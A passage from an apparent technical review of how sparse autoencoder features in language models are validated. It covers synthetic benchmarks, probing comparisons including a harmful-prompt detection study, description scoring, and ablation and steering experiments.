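These figures come from Bal's own re-audit, which retrained both SAEs with a deterministic version of the code. The original run had counted 17 inert latents out of 22 for k = 13, and Bal still reports this in the abstract as "up to 77%" of the features that passed the 0.9 threshold. But the 22 latents were the best matches for all 22 features, including poor matches, and Bal names only one of the 17 inert latents as having passed the threshold. The share of represented features that passed also changed for the k =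 13 SAE, from an average of 11% over three earlier training runs to 18 of 22 in the re-audit. Bal attributes the shift in the counts to the new code converging to different weights. The rate of inert latents is not stable under this design.

All five inert cases in the re-audit occurred because the toy network had stored some features as pairs of opposite directions, and the SAEs learned one latent for each pair. For example, features 1 and 8 have a cosine of −0.9998, and in the k = 4 SAE the same latent was the best match for both. It was active on every test input with feature 1, with a specificity of 535, and on none with feature 8. A latent's value can't be negative, so it can't represent both directions.

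Whether this latent counts as recovering feature 8 depends on the score. Bal uses the absolute cosine, which gives a nearly perfect match. The signed score that Korznikov and colleagues use would give about −1, which nobody would count as recovery. The re-audit is therefore good evidence against ignoring the sign, but weaker evidence that an encoder often misses features whose direction the decoder has right. The best example of such a miss is a single latent with a cosine of 0.924. It was inert when Bal ran the code on Windows but not on Linux, because it was so close to the cutoff for the top 13 places that rounding differences decided whether it was included.

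Steering gave a different result from ablation. When Bal forced the shared latent to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose about 310 times as much as the other outputs moved. The latent therefore works well for producing feature 8, even though it is useless for detecting it. However, the encoder can never output the negative value this requires.

Bal also ran the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using concept directions estimated from hand-written prompts. Of 83 concepts, seven matched a latent at a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven latents was inert. Seven latents are too few to estimate how often matched latents are inert.

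### More realistic data

Features in language depend on each other. Every golden retriever is a dog, and nothing is both a dog and a bird. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a public benchmark with this kind of structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time and frequencies that fall gradually from common to rare. Two thirds of the features are arranged in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent cannot be active together. The others are weakly correlated. By the compressed-sensing rule, this data needs about 210 of its 768 dimensions, so it is much less crowded than the 3,200-feature test.

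The benchmark scores directions by pairing latents with features one to one and averaging the absolute cosines of the pairs. It scores activity separately, treating each latent as a detector of its closest feature and computing an F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

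No SAE design did well on every measure. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, but their F1 peaked at about 0.88 and their reconstructions were poor. Logistic regression probes trained on the same activations reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison was uneven because only the probes had labels, but their success shows that a linear readout can find nearly all of this information in the activations, so superposition alone does not explain the SAEs' errors. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall but lowered precision, and no setting achieved high values of both.

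A matching pursuit SAE encodes an activation in repeated steps instead of one. At each step it picks the latent that best fits what remains of the activation, then subtracts that latent's contribution. It reconstructed the activations better than any other design but scored poorly on both feature directions and feature activity. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same number of features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell, because it was using the accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations more closely. A more powerful encoder can therefore close the amortisation gap in reconstruction and still learn worse features.

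The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so one could object that the test is unfair. With too few latents, mixing several features into one latent reduces the squared error, so perfect recovery may not minimize the training loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this setup on purpose. They think SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, and that a good method should find clean features anyway.

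Results on the benchmark also depend heavily on the training recipe. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it and again found TopK best at recovering directions, with Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best, though they did not test plain TopK. The two groups used different training settings and slightly different scores. Neither ranking is safe to rely on until someone reconciles the results.

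Researchers can also use known features to check the measures themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) applied synthetic versions of the measures used for language-model SAEs to 35 SAEs trained on this data. He also tested a perfect control, an SAE whose directions and activations were exactly those of the first 4,096 true features. One measure, spurious correlation removal, trains a probe on two features that appear together, ablates the latents most associated with the unwanted one, and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. At its standard setting of ten ablated latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect control. With 500 ablated latents, SAEs with better directions tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64).

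Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a handful of latents, did better, because its scores mostly rose with the quality of the directions. But with 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their average cosines with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore have a high probing score even if its directions are quite inaccurate. Chanin could not check measures that depend on written descriptions of latents, because synthetic features have no meaning to describe.

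### Networks trained on known rules

The benchmark's activations don't come from a network that computes anything, so they cannot show whether a network uses a latent. Another approach is to train a real transformer on data with known rules. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, which evaluated SAEs against the states of Othello and chess boards. The moves so far determine the position, so one can check, for instance, whether a latent is active exactly when there is a knight on f3. The position determines when the latent should be active but not what its direction should be, because nobody knows in advance how the network stores the board.

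In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) also used interventions. They trained small two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a fragment of English. Each network produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. In the arithmetic language, operators come before their operands, so the network has to track how many more expressions the string requires. An SAE on the first layer's output had a latent that was active when exactly one more expression was needed.

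If the network used this latent as its counter, fixing it at a high value should make the network stop after one more expression. Menon and colleagues fixed it at its largest value, at zero and at the negative of its largest value. In four example strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the network wrote exactly that many in every case. Similarly, fixing a latent that was active only on adjectives at various values had essentially no effect on which parts of speech appeared in the output.

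These latents had clean descriptions that matched real variables in the grammar, but editing them had no visible effect. A latent can therefore follow a variable the network needs without being what the network relies on. The network must still track the count somehow, since it gets the answers right. It may keep the same information in other latents or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce, so the experiment does not rule out a role for the first layer's output in counting.

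Menon and colleagues then added a causal term to the training loss. It takes two tokens with similar codes, mixes the codes, and penalises the SAE if the output differs from the same mixture of the two original outputs. Latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs now had predictable effects. For example, an adjective latent should make nouns more likely, because only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar. The output became much less grammatical once the effect was large.

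The new loss found no such latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, and none in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the loss favouring latents with a nearly linear effect on the output. The options after an adjective are always the same, but the options after a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object, which the network has to compute through attention. A loss that rewards controllable latents may therefore miss equally important features whose effects are more complicated.

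Knowing the grammar does not reveal which variables the network itself uses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) addresses this by using a language model with a known neuron basis to test whether SAEs or transcoders recover the true MLP vectors more faithfully. However, a model built to have such a basis may be organised differently from an ordinary language model.

### What carries over to language models

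Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "lower-bound test". SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is true by construction in synthetic data. If an SAE fails there, the assumption isn't to blame, and anyone who expects it to do better on a language model, where the assumption may be false, needs to explain why. This argument works only if the synthetic task is no harder than the real one in other ways. That is uncertain for the crowded 3,200-feature test and more plausible for SynthSAEBench, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had no way to determine the right number of features or strength of correlations for it.

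Success in these experiments carries over much less well to other data. TopK SAEs' recovery of the true features fell from 99.9% to 43% when only the features' frequencies changed. On activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with partly random, frozen weights remained competitive with fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the near-perfect recovery was an artefact of the simplified data.

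Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are more optimistic about their own benchmark because it reproduces several patterns seen in language models, such as the good latents and poor reconstructions of Matryoshka SAEs. This supports using the benchmark to choose between designs, but it is weak evidence that a language model's features resemble the benchmark's, since other kinds of data could produce the same patterns. Some concepts may not correspond to single directions, in which case an SAE could recover every feature in the benchmark and still misrepresent the language model.

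## Tests of predictive power on language models

Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they test what the dictionary can predict. They run the model on the SAE's reconstruction of its activations to see whether the model still predicts text well. They check whether a latent's description predicts which texts will activate that latent. They also train classifiers on latents to predict labels on new data, such as whether a prompt is harmful.

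### Running the model on the reconstruction

The usual measure of how well a reconstruction preserves the model's predictions is the loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, a public suite of tests for SAEs, compute it as

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal loss in predicting the next token, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace it.

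Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), zeroing the activation raises it to 11.0, and using the reconstruction raises it to 3.4. The score is (3.4 − 11.0) / (3.0 − 11.0), or 95%. But the loss is still 0.4 nats per token above normal, so the model's probability for the correct token typically falls by about a third (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67).

The score looks good because it compares the reconstruction with zeroing the activation, which makes the model perform very badly. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so the zeroed model in this example does worse than guessing. If the baseline replaced each activation with the average activation, and the loss rose only to 7.0, the same reconstruction would score 90%.

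The zeroed baseline also depends on where the SAE is in the network. Zeroing the output of a single feed-forward layer might raise the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. An SAE there that raised the loss to 3.04 would score 80%, even though it adds a tenth as much loss as the SAE that scored 95%. Scores from different parts of a network are therefore not comparable.

An average loss can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at two places in a text. With the reconstruction, it gives 0.625 at one place and 0.4 at the other. The average loss stays the same, because 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.5 × 0.5, but both predictions have changed. KL divergence detects such changes by comparing the original probabilities p with the new probabilities q over the whole vocabulary:

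KL = Σᵥ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so changes in opposite directions add up.

It is hard to tell from a loss or a KL divergence how much damage is too much. Gao and colleagues therefore found how much compute a model trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss, which gave their figure of 10% of GPT-4's compute.

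All these measures grade the dictionary as a whole, so they cannot validate a single latent.

### Scoring a description

A description such as "Arabic script" is a hypothesis about when a latent is active. Large dictionaries have too many latents for people to check their descriptions, so another language model usually checks them using one of three methods.

In simulation, the judge reads the description and a new text and estimates how active the latent is. The score is the correlation between the estimated and true activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a simplified version in which the judge estimated only the highest activation in each text, on a coarse scale.

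In detection, the judge reads a mix of texts, some of which activate the latent, and picks out the ones that fit the description. This takes less compute than estimating activation values, and the automated score in SAEBench works in a similar way. But detection does not show which token activates the latent, because a latent that is active on "Paris" and one that is active on the word after "Paris" would activate on the same texts.

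Fuzzing highlights some tokens in each text. The judge has to decide whether these are the tokens on which the latent is active, so a description that identifies the right texts but the wrong tokens gets a low score.

Averaging such scores over a dictionary can be misleading. Smith and colleagues describe an SAE in which most latents each respond to one specific pair of words, while a small group of always-active latents does the reconstruction. The average score would be excellent because nearly every latent has a clear description, but most of the latents active on a typical token would have none. They therefore recommend also weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

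Detection also tends to miss descriptions that are too broad, such as "the word stop" for Gao and colleagues' latent that responds to "don't stop" and "can't stop". The judge rejects nearly all the random texts because few of them contain "stop", so the score stays high. Finding the error requires texts that fit the description but do not activate the latent.

### Whether the latent is active on similar text

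Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that already activate it. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples and had it write ten similar texts. The sensitivity score is the share of these new texts that activate the latent. They did not give GPT-4.1-mini a written description of the latent, because an inaccurate description could also produce texts that fail to activate it.

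Their main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

These failures would mean little if GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. Human annotators therefore compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent, and 24 that had activated one, with real examples for the same latent. They did not know which texts had activated the latent. They rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the activating texts "indistinguishable" from the examples.

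The 82 latents are 6% of the well-described ones, so most good descriptions passed the test. The true failure rate could be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the latents in the dictionaries of this size. They left out latents that were active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and those that needed more context than the short excerpts provided. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

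In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the same property in TopK SAEs, using paraphrases instead of new texts on the same theme. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. They called a latent rare if it was active on 0.5–5% of activations. When k rose from 32 to 128, the average probability that a rare latent stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Dictionary size changed this probability by only about two percentage points. The larger k also gave better reconstructions, so choosing k by reconstruction error would have led to less reliable latents.

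A larger k puts TopK's cutoff where many latents have nearly equal scores, so a paraphrase can deactivate latents near the cutoff. In one case, the encoder kept 128 latents, and the lowest-ranked was only 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content, that latent fell to 155th place and became inactive. Of the active latents nearest the cutoff, 94% became inactive after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

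Huang and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalises the SAE when a latent is active on the original text but, on the paraphrase, does not outrank the latents just below the cutoff. On paraphrases they had not used for any design choice, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The method did not help on Gemma 2 9B, where far fewer activations had many latents close to the cutoff.

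The two studies disagree about how the number of active latents affects sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity rose with L0 at a fixed dictionary size, while Huang and colleagues found that it fell with k. Differences in what they measured may explain this. Most of Tian and colleagues' examples came from the texts that activated a latent most strongly, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every active latent. A larger k adds weakly active latents to that count. Huang and colleagues also tested averages of all the activations in a text, although they had trained the SAE to reconstruct single tokens, so their numbers may exaggerate how often a latent becomes inactive in ordinary use. A paraphrase can also remove the word that a latent responds to, in which case the latent should become inactive.

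### Sparse probes against dense probes

If latents correspond to concepts, a few of them should be enough to predict whether a text involves a given concept. The natural baseline for a sparse probe, which uses only those few latents, is a dense probe trained on the whole activation. The latents are computed from the activation, so they cannot contain more information than it does. A sparse probe can therefore outperform a dense one only by excluding irrelevant information, which should help most when training data are scarce or unreliable.

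Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse probes trained on autoencoder latents with standard classifiers trained on the model's activations. They used 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names or front-page headlines, and took activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. For each sparse probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The five baseline classifiers were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

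To make the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then measured whether adding sparse probes to the available methods improved results on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result became slightly worse. Sparse probes also did not help on average when there were as few as two training examples or when the classes were very unequal. When some of the training labels were wrong, the validation labels had errors too, so they compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

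The sparse probes also tended to do worse on eight test sets that differed systematically from the training data. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". The best latent, which had been automatically described as responding to "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase, so its description predicted its activity only in English.

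The strength of the baseline also made a large difference. An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for sparse probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method, the share of tasks on which sparse probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the dense probes were still reading only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once they added a dense probe that could learn which tokens to attend to. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results for SAEs disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

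Some latents predicted a label for the wrong reason. One latent separated ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. It predicted the label because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop.

In another case, the problem was incorrect labels. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences had an AUC of only 0.76 on a standard grammar dataset. Many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels turned out to be ungrammatical, and in a sample of 1,000 labels, 25% differed from the majority vote of three language models. The latent was more accurate than the dense probe on the mislabelled sentences. However, logistic regression could also have revealed the labelling errors, because most of the sentences on which its predictions differed from the labels were also ungrammatical.

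### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues chose a single task of practical importance, detecting prompts whose author wants help with something harmful. They expected sparse probes to do well when the prompts changed, because a probe on a few meaningful latents should have less room to pick up accidental patterns than a probe on a whole activation.

The training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. It also included jailbreaks, which are phrases meant to make a model comply with a harmful request, and harmless instructions that contain harmful text, such as a request to count its words. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that did not occur in training. All activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

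A dense linear probe achieved an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted test set. No single latent could fit even the training data well. Probes with around 20 latents fitted the training data and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the shifted set. The team had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

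The reconstruction had also lost relevant information. A dense probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the activation did worse by only 0.002 on new prompts of the same kind, but by 0.048 on the shifted set.

These results influenced the field partly because Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues also relied on other groups' negative results and said the probing results alone would not have been enough.

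The experiment is harder to interpret as a test of whether latents are features. The model may not represent harmful intent as a concept, and a dense probe can combine hundreds of weak signals into a good classifier. In that case, even a perfect SAE would lose to the dense probe. Smith and colleagues say they became more confused about whether an optimal SAE should win. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly suggest that a dictionary of the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. Losing to a dense probe is therefore weak evidence that the latents of current SAEs are not features, though it is good evidence that these SAEs are a poor choice for detecting a known concept.

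### Finding concepts nobody had listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these negative results come from the wrong kind of task. In probing, the researcher has to name the concept first, and with some labelled examples, a dense probe or a simple prompt will usually detect it better than an SAE. They think SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. To find out what makes people click on a headline, for example, one can train an SAE on headlines and see which latents predict clicks. Latents in one such dictionary responded to protests, economic inequality and "how to" questions.

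Smith and colleagues had a similar experience with their own data. In an early version of the dataset, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so any probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, so the SAE contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect score by helping them clean the data.

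A dense probe can sometimes lead to the same discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their dense classifier for ChatGPT text over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have exposed the problem with full stops. But a sparse probe has an advantage for exploration because it gives a list of latents that someone can inspect separately, while a dense probe gives a single direction that may mix several patterns.

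The distinction explains why SAEs can be worth using even when other methods beat them at probing, but it doesn't remove the need to validate what they find. Once a researcher has named a new concept, it is a known concept and has to predict new data like any other. In addition, a latent that predicts clicks on headlines is evidence about readers, not about how the language model works.

### Predicting what the model will do

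The labels in these experiments describe the text. A more relevant validation test is whether latents predict the model's own behaviour on new prompts, and whether the predictive latents also influence it.

Latents close to a probe's direction often have some influence on a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) began with a probe for whether a statement is true. Ablating the 16 latents closest to the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour on 6.8% of statements, compared with 0.7% for random latents. Ablating 16 latents that were both close to the probe's direction and important according to the model's gradients changed it on 12.1%, so the latents closest to the probe's direction were not the ones with the largest effect on behaviour.

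Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, studied when two Gemma 3 models choose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They used eight datasets, selected latents on some questions and tested them on others, and varied the prompt wording and the order of the options. Latents predicted errors and uncertainty in both models and across the datasets.

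Many of these latents depended on the format of the question. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore scored each latent on how much its activity depended on the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. They discarded any latent that ranked in the top fifth on any of these measures. Their adaptation of HalluSAE, an existing method for predicting hallucinations from latents, predicted well, but 95.5% of the latents it relied on failed this filter.

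They then edited the latents that had passed, one at a time, on the test questions where each was most active. These edits changed the gap in score between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer more than edits to random latents did, and they corrected more errors. But they rarely changed the model's answer, and the same edit could push the model towards the correct answer in one version of a question and away from it in another, even when the two versions meant the same thing.

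A latent can predict errors without causing them. Suppose a model knows little chemistry and has a latent that is active on chemistry questions. The latent will predict wrong answers on new questions, but setting it to zero won't give the model the knowledge it lacks. The latent's direct effect on the gap between the scores of the correct and wrong answers is its value multiplied by d · (u₁ − u₂), where d is the latent's direction and u₁ and u₂ are the directions that raise the correct and wrong answers' scores, respectively. If d is orthogonal to u₁ − u₂, the direct effect is zero, however accurately the latent predicts the error. The latent could still affect the answer through later layers.

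## Interventions on single features

To find out whether a latent affects a model's output, researchers change the latent's value during a run, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the output with that of an unedited run. What they learn depends on the new value they choose and on how they treat the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce.

### Four ways to change a latent

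An SAE splits an activation h into a reconstruction and an error e, so that h = b + Dz + e. To edit the activation, one chooses a new code z′ and adds the decoded difference:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Changing only latent j adds (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ, a multiple of the fixed direction dⱼ, to the activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues call this an error-preserving edit because the error e remains in the activation.

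Zero-ablation, mean-ablation, patching and steering are all edits of this kind and differ only in the new value. Suppose a latent with direction d has the value 8 on the current token, averages 2 over the task's prompts, and has the value 5 on another prompt.

| Intervention | New value | Added to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | −8d |
| Mean-ablation | 2 | −6d |
| Patching from the other prompt | 5 | −3d |
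| Steering with strength 10 | 18 | +10d |

On a token where the latent is inactive, zero-ablation changes nothing, but mean-ablation adds 2d, which switches the latent on. If a latent is always active, with values between 9 and 11 for example, mean-ablation changes it less. It moves the latent by at most about 1, while zero-ablation sets it to 0, a value that never occurs in normal use.

The interventions can therefore rank latents differently. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, a gradient-based score for each latent had a correlation of 0.84 with the effect of patching, 0.36 with the effect of zero-ablation, and 0.19 with the effect of mean-ablation. The two ablation figures are imprecise, because a correlation of 0.36 with the reported p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a sample of only about 50 latents, and the 0.19 is compatible with no correlation.

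### Why the edit should keep the error

Replacing h with an SAE reconstruction that omits the latent in question removes both that latent's contribution and the reconstruction error, so the measured change combines the two effects.

Suppose h = (2, 3). Latent A has direction (1, 0) and value 2, and latent B has direction (0, 1) and value 2. The reconstruction is (2, 2) and the error is (0, 1). The model's score for the correct answer is ½h₁ + 2h₂, which is 7 here. Ablating A while keeping the error gives (0, 3) and a score of 6, so A contributes 1 point. The shortcut, which drops the error, gives (0, 2) and a score of 4. This 3-point loss makes A look three times as important as it is, because 2 of the points come from the missing error.

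The error can also hide an effect. If h is (2, 1.5), the same reconstruction leaves an error of (0, −0.5), and the original score is 4. The shortcut again gives 4, so A appears to do nothing.

Comparing two reconstructions, one with the latent and one without, avoids the mixture. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses this comparison to study logit changes. In the first example the scores are 5 and 4, and the difference of 1 is the correct effect for A. But both runs lack the reconstruction error, and a nonlinear model may respond differently without it. If the score were ReLU(½h₁ + 2h₂ − 4.5), ablating A would lower it from 2.5 to 1.5 with the error present, but only from 0.5 to 0 without it.

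The error matters in real models too. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examined how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. Removing the error terms from the circuit eliminated the circuit's performance, but restoring a narrow group of latents in the middle-to-late layers fully recovered it. If an experiment discards the error in a case like this, the behaviour may be gone before any latent is ablated.

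### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Ablation tests necessity by removing a latent's contribution and checking whether the output changes. A negative result is hard to interpret because another latent may carry the same information. If the model uses both latents but either is enough to produce the output, removing only one changes nothing.

Steering tests sufficiency by raising the latent where it would normally be inactive and checking whether the described behaviour appears. Patching is a narrower test of whether the latent's value accounts for the difference between two particular prompts. For example, one can copy a latent's value from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris and see whether the model now names Japan as the country. As Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, a finding of necessity or sufficiency holds only for the interventions and contexts tested.

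An edit is specific if it changes what the feature's description predicts and little else. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that ablating a single French latent in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French but left intact its comprehension of French and its results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. "French" is therefore too broad a description of this latent, and "writing in French" is more accurate. Someone who looked only at the generated text might have concluded that the model no longer knew the language.

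Almost any large edit changes the output somewhat, so ablation results need controls, and Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend several. A null edit passes the activation through the same code without changing any latent, and should have no effect. An edit of the same size elsewhere shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all. Taking replacement values from real prompts keeps the latent within its usual range, and measuring unrelated behaviour reveals side effects.

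*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports that ablating nine latents together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task that required looking up a label in the prompt. As a control, the researchers ablated 20 random sets of nine latents with similar activation frequency and strength, and accuracy averaged 93.6%. The comparison shows that the chosen latents mattered as a set, but not that each one did.

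Testing every latent in a large dictionary can also produce many false positives. If someone tests 16,000 latents that have no effect, and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, about 800 will pass by chance. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a test that compares runs with and without the ablation and accumulates evidence for each latent. It limits the expected share of false positives among the latents that pass, and researchers can stop collecting data at any point without invalidating the result.

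### Predicting ablation effects from gradients

Ablating every latent one by one is slow, so researchers often use attribution, a gradient-based estimate of an edit's effect. Guo and colleagues compared attribution with real ablations in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE for each model. Their tasks included recalling facts, finding antonyms and doing arithmetic. They zero-ablated one latent at a time, kept the reconstruction error, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

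Among ablations with a non-zero effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. The probe-implied change, which uses a regression slope instead of a gradient, had the right direction in 17–35%.

The probe scored below chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Their probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for every latent that was inactive there. They later fitted probes to averages over all the prompt's tokens, which mostly fixed this problem. These probes' predictions still differed in sign from the gradient's in 16–54% of cases and were typically several times larger. The probe's disadvantage is therefore real, but the headline comparison exaggerates it.

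The gradient predicted the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. Within a task, the correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models.

One of their examples shows how much a statistical ranking can differ from causal effects. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. A statistical importance measure selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large, so the 23rd latent had been suppressing the correct answer. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations for the two ablations, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

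Guo and colleagues chose this example using a rule they specified after their main analyses. The rule required latents chosen by attribution to have larger effects than latents chosen by the statistical measure, and only Gemma 2 9B on this task qualified. On two similar prompts, about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the 23rd latent also raised the probability of the correct answer, but only by 0.014 and 0.007.

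### Latents for a single word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that are active on one word and its close variants. The descriptions of these latents are easy to check, which removes one source of doubt from the causal test. They screened 3.9 million latents across six models and three families of SAEs (grouped by training method) and ablated only the single-token ones.

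For the ablations, they picked latents whose direction was much closer to one token's embedding (the model's input vector for that token) than to any other's. Wherever such a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution and measured that token's logit. As controls, they ablated other latents from the same SAE with similar average activation. After correction for the number of tests, ablating the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 layers. Most of the exceptions came from one small model, Gemma 3 1B, where only 27 of 51 tests succeeded.

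The measurement supports a weaker claim than the causal necessity Cho and colleagues describe. A latent for "dog" is active on the word "dog", and the logit at that point is the model's score for "dog" as the next word. Text rarely repeats a word immediately, so lowering this score may not harm the model's predictions. Many of the effects were also small. For latents that respond to ordinary nouns, the logit fell by 0.06 on average, which lowers the odds of the token by about 6%. For latents that respond to numbers, the average fall was 0.52.

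The way Cho and colleagues selected latents could also have produced part of the effect. GPT-2, for example, uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to compute their logits, so subtracting a direction that resembles a token's embedding tends to lower that token's logit directly. They therefore also compared the selected latents with control latents that were equally close to a token's embedding. The difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases they tested, so selection does not account for the whole effect.

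The effect of an ablation also depended on depth. On Gemma 2 2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers changed the final logit 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter, but early ablations disturbed subsequent layers more. Measuring only the final output therefore tends to underestimate what early latents do.

Cho and colleagues also report that the causal roles of latents differ between SAE families. After each ablation, they multiplied the edited activation directly by the model's output matrix and checked whether the token's rank stayed within twice its previous value. The rank stayed within this limit for 96–98% of LlamaScope latents and 62–71% of Gemma Scope latents on Gemma 2. They take this as evidence that LlamaScope latents are redundant.

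However, their tests across all layers used LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, and the other families only on Gemma models, so the difference could come from the language models. A Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma 3 1B reached 91%, which also doesn't fit a simple split by family. Better evidence comes from 627 pairs of latents for the same tokens in the same Gemma models, where latents from BatchTopK SAEs disturbed later layers more than their Gemma Scope counterparts. An ablation result from one dictionary may therefore not hold for another, even when both latents have the same description.

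### The same edit in different contexts

Ablating a latent always moves the activation along the same line, but later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* examined this in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using three SAE designs with about 65,000 latents each. The researchers ablated each latent they studied in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how all the logits changed. They then checked whether the changes pointed in one direction, lay in a space of a few dimensions, or were scattered.

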